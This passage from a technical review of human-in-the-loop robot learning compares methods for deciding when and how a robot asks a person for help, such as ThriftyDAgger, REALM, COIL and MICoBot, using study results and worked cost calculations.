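The robot used five copies of its policy and asked for help if the disagreement between them did not fall far enough over the first step. Disagreement usually fell more sharply in successful trials than in failed ones, while the amount of disagreement hardly distinguished the two. Thompson and colleagues set the thresholds on 30 trials and tested them on 40 others. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40.

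| Disagreement that triggers a request | Failures missed, out of 21 | Needless requests, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| About position | 2 | 4 |
| About rotation | 2 | 8 |
| About either | 1 | 9 |

With the position signal, success rose from 47.5% to 95%, and the robot asked for help in 23 of the 40 trials. By the formula, the expected number of failures is 2 + 4w with this signal and 1 + 9w if the robot asks when either signal calls for help. Asking on either signal is therefore better if a needless request has less than a one in five chance of causing a failure elsewhere.

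The thresholds came from trials on chicken and also worked on beef. But on a new task with two arms, the position signal led to seven requests in ten trials, though the robot needed help in only one. The rotation signal led to a single request, in the trial where help was needed, but one case is weak evidence of its reliability.

### Four older rules

Researchers still compare new methods with four rules from 2017 to 2021. In a human-gated method, the person decides when an intervention begins, and in a robot-gated method, the robot does.

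In the human-gated method of *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a driver takes the wheel whenever a learning car looks unsafe and keeps it until she presses a button. The car learns only from what she does while in control. In a simulation where the car had to weave between parked vehicles, it learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger, which switched control between driver and car at random. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the switching felt like a delay in the steering and made the driver's corrections worse. They warn that the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

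SafeDAgger is robot-gated: the robot hands control to the person when a classifier predicts that their actions would differ by more than a set amount. The same classifier determines when the robot takes control back, so control can switch rapidly between the two.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses separate thresholds for starting and ending help. The robot still asks for help when the predicted difference between its actions and the person's exceeds the first threshold. Once the person is in control, the robot can compare her real actions with its own, and it takes over again only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. If the first threshold is 5 cm and the second is 2 cm, a difference that varies between 3 and 4 cm no longer causes switching.

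They measured the burden on the person as

burden = L × number of switches + number of human actions

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because each involves two switches. Two interventions of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second.

In a test with a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials and SafeDAgger in two. LazyDAgger used 21 switches of control and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger used 53 switches and 34 actions. LazyDAgger therefore placed less burden on the person if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from the person's.

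*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot ask for help when a situation is novel or risky. A situation is novel if copies of the robot's policy disagree strongly, and risky if a second network estimates a low chance of completing the task. Setting a mug down between two glasses may be familiar and still risky. A person chooses how often the robot should ask, such as at 1% of steps, and the program sets the thresholds for novelty and risk at the levels that only 1% of past situations exceeded.

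The researchers compared the rules on a simulated task in which an arm threads a ring onto a peg. The middle columns give averages per successful training trial.

| Rule | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone after training | Success with help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
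| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but kept them in control longest. By these averages, its burden was lower than LazyDAgger's only if taking control and giving it back together took longer than about 52 actions. The extra human data probably helped it learn but doesn't fully explain its performance, since a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per trial and reached a success rate of only 49%.

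The rule had a clearer advantage when ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. The volunteers also found more matching cards and took fewer actions to help the robots. With HG-DAgger, the volunteers didn't play the game and watched the robots full time, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks.

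### Asking when a diffusion policy is torn between movements

He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, take the signal from the diffusion policy itself. Such a policy works by repeatedly predicting which part of a movement is noise. At each step, the program picks positions near the gripper and has the network make this prediction for each one. The results are arrows pointing towards where the gripper might go next. The program groups the arrows into clusters and calculates

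uncertainty = D + α × V

D measures how far the clusters point in different directions. For two clusters, it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. V is the spread within the clusters, and α sets its weight when it is added to D. The robot asks for help when this total exceeds a level that only 5% of steps in a validation set reached. A person then controls the robot for four steps at a time.

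The table shows how many steps of human control each method needed to succeed in every trial of three simulated tasks. HULA, from *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), asks for help when the robot's expected reward is very uncertain. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) decides when to ask using a diffusion policy's error in predicting noise.

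| Method | Lifting new objects | Stacking cups | Opening the right drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HULA, adapted to recorded data | 55.7 | 54.0 | 21.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.5 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| Diff-DAgger | 30.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| He and colleagues | 16.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Person controls everything | 76.6 | 147.8 | 114.8 |

Some of the difference comes from the policies themselves rather than from when they asked for help. ThriftyDAgger's policy was worse at working alone, so it needed a lower threshold. Diff-DAgger is a fairer comparison because it also uses a diffusion policy.

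On four tasks with a real arm, people controlled about 8% of the steps, and the robot always succeeded. After training on 80 steps of human control, the robot lifted unfamiliar objects by itself in 63% of trials, up from 16%. Training instead on 132 steps of complete demonstrations raised the rate only to 31%.

Because D treats different possible movements as uncertainty, it works well when the robot does not know which drawer the person wants. But like other measures of disagreement, it can also make the robot ask for help when any of the possible movements would work. When picking up a nut, the real arm asked for help at the grasp, where the demonstrations contained several ways to line up the gripper. Those requests were unnecessary if all of these ways would have worked.

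A robot can also ask for help after an attempt instead of during it. *VR-DAgger* (2026) looks only at failed attempts, finds the three moments of greatest uncertainty in each, and has a person correct the robot there. Nobody has to watch whole attempts, but the method suits only tasks where failure does no lasting harm.

### Learning when to ask

A separate network can learn when a robot should ask for help. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) added such a network to a navigation policy that was already trained. Training rewarded the network for success and penalised it for unnecessary human actions, with a route-planning program standing in for the human.

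Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark called YRC-Bench for a harder version of the problem, in which a "novice" program never meets the expert during training. For each step in which the expert acts, the score falls by

α × average reward per step

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 help is free, and at α = 1 a novice that leaves everything to the expert ends up with about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of α, because the cost of help varies from one use to another.

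They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments. In several, asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in advance, did better than more sophisticated rules. In ten environments, a network that had trained with the expert on the test tasks did much better, so the available rules left a lot of room for improvement. All the experts were programs, which, unlike people, do not get tired or annoyed.

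### Predicting whether a person's help will be useful

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the fact that operators differ and their help is not always useful. The robot explores unfamiliar places, and when it gets stuck, a remote operator can give it a point to walk to. One part of its network predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, and another predicts how much it will make with help. These predictions correspond roughly to p and r in the cost rule. They shape what the network learns, but a third part decides whether to ask.

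The network learned from 134 simulated missions and did not change afterwards. It can take an operator's recent interventions into account, but it does not keep learning about her. The reward also does not account for the operator's time. An alert that led to help and some progress earned between 6 and 11 points, a step of progress without help earned 1, and an alert that led to no progress lost 1.

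In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the network with three alternatives. The first raised an alert if the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The second applied fixed thresholds to the two predictions. The third, LinUCB, learned when to ask based on the current situation, without planning ahead. With simulated novice operators, the robot explored 217 square metres using the network, 206 using LinUCB, 205 using the fixed thresholds and 190 using the simple alert rule. The order was the same with simulated experts.

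Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order.

| | No alerts | Simple alert rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
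| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, but the difference in trust was not. People also rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. The study is good evidence that a robot can ask less often and still get more done, but weaker evidence that learning was necessary, because the real-world test did not include LinUCB or the fixed thresholds.

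### When people would step in

A robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when to intervene, so Zhao argues in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* that robots should calibrate their requests for help to the person. For example, an owner may want the robot to ask about every porcelain cup, however sure it is, but never about mugs.

The study with the Spot robot suggests one reason for the mismatch. Participants mainly stepped in when they saw the robot stop, slow down or return to places it had already been. Disagreement between copies of a network is not visible to a person and may arise while the robot is moving smoothly.

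HG-DAgger included an early method for calibrating a threshold to a person. Each time the driver took over, the car recorded how much the copies of its policy disagreed, and the program set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. If the disagreement at the last five of 20 takeovers was 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, the threshold would be 0.35. But a robot that used this threshold to decide when to ask for help would not ask at two of those five moments. The average also leaves out the times when disagreement was just as high but the driver let the car continue, so it doesn't measure how many requests she would find unnecessary.

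A person's judgement about when the robot needs help is not always the right standard either. On the ring-and-peg task, the robot learned more when ThriftyDAgger chose the times for help than when the person did. If the owner has not noticed that the porcelain cup is at risk, a robot calibrated to her interventions will not ask about it. Calibration can make requests more welcome, but the robot still needs an independent estimate of the chance of failure.

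### Robots that are confident about the wrong goal

A robot can also learn the wrong goal and pursue it skilfully, perhaps without ever being uncertain. Suppose it should give the porcelain cup its own space but has learned to give that space to the last cup off the rack. When the porcelain cup comes off first one day, the robot stacks it and carefully puts a mug in the empty spot.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

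Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help would solve this. Their program could ask an expert program for its next action, and they tried each rule for when to ask on 1,000 levels. Five rules based on how sure the program was of its action all did better than never asking. However, the program mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it came to the coin.

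Asking at random worked significantly better than all five, and about as well as the best rule for detecting unusual observations. It can work because the program is likely to ask early enough for the help to matter. If it asks on 10% of steps, the chance that it asks at least once in the 20 steps before the coin is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. However, a household robot that asked at random would exhaust the people living with it.

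Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the test levels themselves to see what a better rule could do. The network that received the game's image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other, which received only the original program's internal signals, asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the original program had probably never learned to represent the coin, because running to the right had always been enough. This is not proof, because the second network may have failed to use information about the coin that was available in those signals.

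The same four researchers later found a similar pattern more widely in their YRC-Bench study (Danesh and colleagues). In 15 of the 19 environments, networks that learned when to ask for help did better when they could see the raw observations than when they had only the novice's internal signals. These networks had trained on the test tasks, so the result shows that the raw observations contain useful information, but not how a robot could learn to use it before anything goes wrong.

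The objection therefore applies strongly to rules that rely only on the robot's own confidence. Other methods use outside evidence. UPS compares predicted outcomes with the person's instruction, and ConformalDAgger raises its uncertainty estimate when the person's actions differ from its predictions. Neither method helps if the instruction does not mention the porcelain cup and nobody corrects the robot.

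### Signs of a badly set rule

A robot that asks constantly may have too low a threshold or may be treating harmless choices as risks. Constant asking can also happen when failures are rare. In the surgical study, the position signal caught about 90% of failures and gave false alarms in 21% of the trials without failures. That was acceptable because the robot would have failed in half of all the trials. If a household robot with the same rates would mishandle only 20 of 1,000 cups, it would make about 18 useful requests and 206 needless ones. An engineer should therefore count how many requests were necessary as well as how many failures the robot caught.

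Some robots ask too late for anyone to help. The program in CoinRun did this at the wall, and He and colleagues saw a similar delay with Sentinel, a method that looks for inconsistency between successive actions. A robot stacking cups might already have knocked one over by the time Sentinel raised an alarm. Designers can check for this problem by comparing the time between the request and the failure with the time the person needs to take control. If the porcelain cup tips three seconds after the alert and the owner needs ten, the robot has to ask earlier or move more slowly. Lowering the threshold for asking helps only if the warning signal rises before the cup starts to tip.

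When a task changes and the robot doesn't ask for help, the problem is harder to notice because the robot seems to be succeeding. An engineer can test for this by changing something on purpose, such as which shelf the mugs belong on, and checking whether the robot asks more often. In normal use, a falling help rate may mean that the robot has learned the task or that it is confidently doing the wrong thing. To find out which, someone has to check the cupboard now and then, including the mugs the robot put away without asking.

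## Choosing what to ask for and how to spend a person's effort

Once a robot has decided to interrupt its owner, it can ask for anything from a single word to a full demonstration. Many of the methods described so far fix this choice in advance. KnowNo always asks a multiple-choice question, for example, and ThriftyDAgger always hands over the controls. A more flexible robot could choose among these requests:

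| Request | In the kitchen | What the robot can learn | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | "Upper shelf or lower shelf?" | Which listed option she prefers, and nothing about options not on the list | A look and a word |
| Stated preference | "Where do porcelain cups go?" | A rule that may cover every similar object | Some thought and a sentence |
| Correction | She changes a path the robot has just shown her | How a better movement differs from the robot's own | Watching, then a short adjustment |
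| Partial control | She sets the tilt of the cup while the robot moves it | The right value for the one thing in doubt | Steady attention to a simple control |
| Full teleoperation | She steers the arm to the shelf | A way through this particular situation | Constant attention to every direction of movement |
| Demonstration | She shows the whole task from the start | A skill it can use again | Usually the most time and practice |
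| Doing the task | She puts the cup away herself | Nothing, unless the robot watches and learns | The work the robot was meant to save her |

There is little direct evidence on how much effort these requests take. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared workload ratings from two groups of 12 people. One group chose between pairs of simulated movements, and the other demonstrated movements by moving a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the choices and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the choices and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between movements is clearly less physically demanding, but it may take about as much thought.

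### Information per unit of cost

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let a robot choose among four kinds of request: a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two movements, and a yes-or-no verdict on one movement. The program keeps a large sample of reward functions that the person might have. It then works like this:

1. It generates possible movements from the robot's current position and lists the requests the robot could make about them.
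2. For each request, it calculates how probable every answer would be under each sampled reward function.
3. From these probabilities, it calculates how much information the answer should provide.
4. It adjusts this figure for the cost of the request, and the robot makes the request with the highest result.
5. It fits the sample of reward functions again, using the new answer and all the earlier ones.

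The expected information gain in step 3 is

gain = average over w of Σ P(c given w) × log₂ [P(c given w) / P(c)], summed over the possible answers c

Here w is one of the sampled reward functions, and P(c) is the probability of answer c averaged over all of them. If every reward function predicts the same answer, the gain is zero. The formula extends the earlier bit count from yes-or-no questions to any kind of answer, including a whole demonstration.

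Fitzgerald and colleagues rate the effort of giving a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a choice at 10 and a verdict at 5. They divide the information gain by the logarithm of the effort, which makes differences in effort matter much less than dividing by the effort itself would. Suppose a demonstration would provide 3 bits and a verdict 1 bit. Dividing by the effort gives 0.15 for the demonstration and 0.20 for the verdict, so the robot should ask for the verdict. Dividing by the logarithm gives 1.00 and 0.62, so it should ask for the demonstration.

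The result also depends on the units used for the costs. With costs of 20 for a demonstration and 5 for a verdict, a demonstration has to provide 1.86 times as much information as a verdict to be chosen. Multiplying both costs by ten lowers that to 1.35 times. An engineer would therefore have to tune the costs and could not simply enter the minutes each request takes.

When the person's effort was not counted, a robot using INQUIRE began simulations of three control and arrangement problems by asking for a demonstration, then mostly asked for choices between movements. In a fourth problem, where demonstrations were not available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to choices. When effort was counted, it asked for more verdicts. Averaged over all the problems, the robot using INQUIRE learned better than robots that used one kind of request or a fixed order. Its advantage was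 greatest when it had to make all 20 requests from the same position, because repeated demonstrations from one position are nearly identical.

The teacher was a program that always gave the best answer available to it. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that people make mistakes, and that how much harm a mistake does depends on what the robot asked for. A clumsy demonstration still shows roughly what the person wants, whereas a mistaken yes or no indicates the opposite.

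The tendency to start with a demonstration has some theoretical support. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing preference questions gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse order. The demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of what the person wants, and the questions refine it. The proof assumes that people demonstrate nearly optimally, with random errors.

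People's errors often follow a pattern. Someone carrying a cup may watch the edge of the shelf closely and forget about the glass beside it. The robot could conclude from the demonstration that distance from the glass does not matter, and then waste its first questions correcting this mistake. Merker and colleagues adjust the robot's estimates of how much each feature matters before it asks anything. A separate method identifies the features that the person handled carelessly, and a language model picks out those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then keeps its estimate for well-demonstrated features, discards it for neglected ones and sets it close to zero for irrelevant ones. As a result, the usual calculation of information gain favours pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features.

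In simulation, this raised the robot's reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. In a study with 12 people, it also gave significantly better results after ten questions. However, the researchers told the program which feature the demonstrations had neglected. When the program has to work this out and wrongly labels a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot loses something it had already learned and has to ask about it again.

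### Matching the request to the uncertainty

INQUIRE and the method of Merker and colleagues help a robot learn a reward function over many questions. A robot halfway through a movement also needs to know what kind of help would get it through the next few seconds. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) selects the kind of help based on the pattern of movements that a diffusion policy proposes. The robot asks a person to choose when the proposed movements form two separate paths, and to teleoperate it when they spread in every direction.

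The program samples 50 possible movements and measures their spread as entropy, h. It then estimates how much entropy would remain after each kind of help:

- With no help, all the spread in the samples remains.
- For a choice between two options, the program sorts the samples into two groups and takes the average entropy within the groups, weighted by their size.
- For partial control, it finds the direction in which the samples vary most and replaces that variation with the small errors of a person's steering. The variation in other directions remains.
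- For full teleoperation, only the person's steering errors remain, however widely the samples are spread.

It converts each estimate into a value:

value = λ × (h_max − h) / (h_max − h_min)

The fraction is 1 if the robot would be as certain as a person steering it, and 0 if every action in the training range would be equally likely. The program averages h over the next few time steps. The penalty λ is smaller for requests that need more input. In their user study, Hagenow and Shah set λ to 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for partial control and 0.862 for teleoperation.

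The table applies these penalties to four invented cases. In the second row, for example, a choice would bring the fraction to 0.99, so its value is 0.954 × 0.99 = 0.94.

| Movements proposed for the cup | No help | Choice | Partial control | Teleoperation | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | None |
| Two paths, one to each shelf | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | Choice |
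| One path, with many different tilts of the cup | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 | Partial control |
| Spread in every direction | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.86 | Teleoperation |

Hagenow and Shah first tested the estimates on simulated paths with known kinds of uncertainty. The program identified every point where a path split in two. It was right on 87.0% of steps that needed teleoperation, 80.5% of those that needed partial control and 85.6% of those that needed no help. It would have asked for unnecessary help on the remaining 14.4% of that last group. Many of the errors occurred where the kind of uncertainty changed.

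Ten people then helped a real robot arm pick up a key-shaped part, fit it into a holder and drop it into one of two bins. The robot's policy used no camera images, so only the person could see where the part lay, how the holder was turned and which bin was correct. Lights on the arm showed what kind of help the robot was requesting. Each participant also worked with a robot that asked for full teleoperation whenever its proposed actions varied too much.

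All ten participants completed the task with both robots. With REALM, they needed significantly less time and gave significantly less input, and they did not rate their workload significantly higher even though it made more kinds of request. Seven preferred REALM. The other three liked having only one mode and more control.

The measure of input counted each step of teleoperation as five units and each step of partial control or choice as one, so it favoured a robot that avoids teleoperation. The saving in time does not depend on these weights. However, the task contained a different kind of uncertainty at each stage, and the study did not include a robot that followed a fixed schedule of requests. The study is good evidence that offering several kinds of help is useful, but weaker evidence that the robot needs entropy estimates to choose among them.

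REALM assumes that varied actions mean the robot needs help, which is false for a mug that it can grasp on either side. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge the problem but argue that their method limits the damage, because a needless request is less of a burden if it takes little input. The owner would only have to press a button to choose a side of the mug, whereas another robot might have made her steer the arm, but the interruption would still be unnecessary.

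The method offers no such protection when all 50 samples agree on the wrong movement. Participants in the study could take over only when the robot asked, although Hagenow and Shah suggest letting people take over without being asked in future versions.

### Planning requests for a whole sequence of tasks

A request that takes too much of a person's effort to be worthwhile for one cup may be worthwhile if ten similar cups are still on the rack. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called COIL that takes later tasks into account. At each task, the robot can act alone or ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference or do the task herself.

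COIL treats this as a facility location problem, which comes from logistics. A company has to supply a number of towns. Each warehouse costs something to open, and each delivery from a warehouse to a town costs something too. The company looks for the set of warehouses that minimizes

total cost = Σ f_i over the open warehouses + Σ (cheapest delivery to town j) over all towns

where f_i is the cost of opening warehouse i. In COIL, the tasks are the towns. When the person does a task herself, this is like a warehouse that can supply only one town. A lesson is a more expensive warehouse that can also supply later tasks of the same kind. A skill that the robot already has costs nothing to open, but each use of it still has a delivery cost.

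Finding the lowest-cost plan exactly can take too long, so COIL uses a standard approximation that repeatedly opens the warehouse with the lowest cost per town it would supply. This method guarantees that the plan's cost is within a set limit of the lowest possible, but only when the planner does not also have to decide whether to ask for preferences.

In the medium-cost case, Vats and colleagues set the cost at 10 when the robot does a task, 80 when the person does it, 100 for teaching the robot a skill and 20 for stating a preference. The table compares teaching the robot to handle a new kind of object with having the person handle it. It leaves out the chance that the robot fails after being taught.

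| Times the object appears | Robot learns it | Person does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 + 20 + 20 = 140 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 + 20 + 30 = 150 | 240 |

Learning is therefore worthwhile from an object's second appearance. If teaching takes 200 units of effort, learning is worthwhile only from the fourth. If teaching takes 50, learning and not learning require the same effort even for an object that appears once.

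Vats and colleagues tested COIL in a simulated grid world where a robot delivered 15 objects of up to nine kinds. C-ADL, the closest competitor, also plans when to learn and when to leave tasks to the person, but it asks for a preference whenever its confidence is below 80%. The other two methods choose requests by information gain or by a version of confidence-based autonomy. The last row shows the result if the person did all 15 tasks.

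| Method | Teaching costs 50 | Teaching costs 100 | Teaching costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 630.67 | 839.67 | 1,158.0 |
| C-ADL | 630.67 | 893.0 | 1,199.67 |
| Information gain | 630.67 | 974.0 | 1,309.67 |
| Confidence-based autonomy | 630.67 | 974.0 | 1,660.67 |
| Person does everything | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the medium-cost case, COIL and C-ADL asked for almost the same number of lessons. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from preference requests, which averaged 4.13 for COIL and 6.87 for C-ADL. C-ADL asked where objects should go and then left some of those objects to the person. When teaching had a high cost, COIL left 13.2 of the 15 tasks to the person, and its total cost was only 3.5% lower than having no robot at all. Its difference from C-ADL was not statistically significant.

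#### When to ask about a preference

COIL avoids useless preference requests by looking one step ahead. It first calculates the cost of the best plan under its current beliefs. Then it makes a new plan for each answer the person could give and averages the costs of these plans, weighted by how probable each answer is. The robot asks if this average plus the cost of asking is no higher than the cost of the current plan.

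Suppose the robot can already handle mugs and believes with probability b that they belong on the lower shelf. Putting one on the wrong shelf costs 100. For a single mug, the expected cost is 10 + 100(1 − b) without asking and 30 with asking, so the robot should ask if b is at most 0.8. For five mugs, the expected costs are 50 + 500(1 − b) and 70, so it should ask if b is at most 0.96. If the robot can use an answer five times, it should ask even when it is fairly sure. C-ADL's fixed limit of 80% would be right only for the single mug.

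#### When teaching does not work

A lesson can fail, so COIL also estimates the chance that teaching will succeed:

λ = α / (α + β)

Here α counts successful lessons and β failed ones, and both start at values chosen in advance. If they start at 3 and 1, the estimate λ is 0.75, and after two failures it falls to 3/6 = 0.5. COIL adds an expected penalty of 100 × (1 − λ) to each planned use of the skill, so at 0.5 the cost of each use is 60 instead of 10. The robot's cost per object would then be only 20 below the person's, and it would need more than six objects to make up for the combined cost of 120 for teaching and the preference.

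This estimate mattered in a simulation with 30 objects of seven kinds, including a mug too wide for the robot's gripper. At medium teaching cost, COIL's average total cost was 1,722, compared with 1,940 for a version that did not learn from failed lessons and 1,990 for C-ADL. At high teaching cost, the totals were 2,099, 2,495 and 2,644. The person could have moved all 30 objects for 2,400, so the two robots that did not learn from failed lessons were worse than no robot. The information-gain method left all 30 objects to the person but still asked for 6.4 preferences on average, for a total of 2,528.

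Vats and colleagues also tested a real arm that sorted 20 objects from a conveyor belt into three boxes. They lowered the cost of the person doing a task to 50, and made one of the 12 kinds of object five times as likely to appear as any other. Over four runs, COIL cost 870 on average, 19% less than C-ADL's 1,075. The paper's text gives the reduction as 23%, which is roughly how much more C-ADL cost than COIL. COIL asked for 1.5 preferences per run, and C-ADL asked for 14. Having the person sort every object would have cost 1,000, so COIL cost 13% less than that and C-ADL cost 7.5% more.

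In a fifth run, the robot could not learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the mug's shiny surface confused the camera system. COIL stopped requesting lessons after one and left all the mugs to the person, while C-ADL kept asking her for more. COIL's total in that run was 1,280, so even a planner that adapts can do badly when the robot cannot learn to handle the object it most needs to.

#### What COIL needs to know

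COIL needs the sequence of tasks in advance, and its choices can depend heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the porcelain cup is on the rack once every evening. At medium costs, a robot that plans one evening at a time leaves the cup to its owner every night, because the total cost is 130 if she teaches it and 80 if she handles the cup herself. If the robot plans for a week, it asks her to teach it, because the totals are then 190 and 560.

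The planner also assumes that preferences come from a fixed list and do not change, so nothing prompts it to ask again after the owner changes her mind about the shelves. It relies on engineers to specify which objects are similar enough to share a skill, and their groupings may fail for an object such as a thin-rimmed cup grouped with the mugs.

The experimenters set the costs and did not measure how tired or annoyed a person became. On the conveyor, a trained program supplied the demonstrations instead of a person. Vats and colleagues mention an earlier argument that questions are harder to answer when they force a person to keep changing context, but COIL assigns a cost of 20 to every preference request, whether it comes as part of a series or interrupts a phone call. The results show that COIL is good at minimizing a given list of costs, but not that it would reduce the burden on a real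 owner whose costs are different.

### Letting the person propose the division of work

COIL's person does whatever the robot asks. A real owner may refuse, or she may offer to do something before the robot thinks of asking. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a system called MICoBot in which either side can propose who does each step. It compares two costs:

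person's cost = (α / p) × t_H
robot's cost = t_R

Here t_H is the time the person would need, α is how much a second of her time is worth compared with a second of the robot's, and p is the chance that she agrees, which a language model estimates from the conversation so far. The robot's expected time, t_R, includes the time it would lose if it failed.

Suppose α = 3, the person needs 20 seconds and p is 0.75. Her weighted time is then 80 seconds. If the robot's expected time is 130 seconds because it often drops the object, it should ask her. If she has just turned down two requests and p falls to 0.4, her weighted time rises to 150 seconds, and the robot should try the step itself. If she says she wants to do a particular step, the planner treats this as a constraint. If she asks for something the robot cannot do, the robot tells her so.

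Eighteen people worked with a mobile robot in a mock apartment, six on each of three tasks: opening a package and pouring its contents into a bowl, assembling a toy car, and packing a gift box. They could sit on a couch and do their own work in the meantime. For comparison, they also worked with a version of the robot in which a language model divided up the steps by itself.

| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
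|---|---|---|
| Whole task completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
| Steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

The language model's information covered which skills the robot had but not how well they worked, and the model often gave the robot steps it could not do. MICoBot had learned from simulated attempts how long each skill would take and how often it would fail.

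People also did more than twice as much work with MICoBot, which could explain its success. To check this, Yu and colleagues calculated the result of giving the person the same share of steps at random. Even with a robot that never failed at a step it was capable of and a person who always agreed, random assignment did worse than MICoBot. So it mattered which steps the person did, as well as how many.

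People agreed to 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and to 86% after discussion. One participant wanted the robot to open the package with scissors. The robot explained that it could not and offered to bring them, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. This was a sensible division of work, but a robot that is good at changing people's minds could also wear them down. The formula treats a refusal as a sign that help is less likely, and has no term for the possibility that the person would rather leave the task undone.

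The robot was less able to accept a proposal it had not planned for. When another participant asked it to lift the toy car so that she could smooth out the tissue paper underneath, it replied that it could not wrap the ribbons. MICoBot works through a fixed list of steps, with either the robot or the person acting at one time, so it could not represent both working on the same step together.

### Several robots and one person

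A household might eventually have one robot in the kitchen, another doing laundry and a third in the garden, all with questions for the same owner. While the owner answers one robot, the others have to wait. In the ThriftyDAgger study, each of three robots decided for itself when to ask.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied how to coordinate such questions. Their agents are software programs that each lack one piece of information. An agent can ask the person, search records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

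Wang and colleagues proved that no score based on each task alone, such as one for urgency, can always give the best order for answering questions. In their example, the person is always available. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the missing information for A, a 10% chance for B and no chance for C. The table shows the expected total penalty.

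| Waiting questions | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only agents A and B have questions, the person should answer A first because its question is more urgent. If agent C also has a question, she should answer B before A. A will probably find its own answer by searching while she helps B, which leaves her free to help C. If she answers A first, B and C will probably both have to wait for her.

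The exact solution becomes too large to compute when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving every pair of tasks exactly and calculating how much the two delay each other. They call this the pairwise price of shared attention. If neither agent can search or do other work, the price is

min(w_i, w_j) / a

where w is the cost of one period's delay and a is the chance that the person is available. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is free half the time, it is 1 / 0.5 = 2, because the less urgent task has to wait two extra periods on average.

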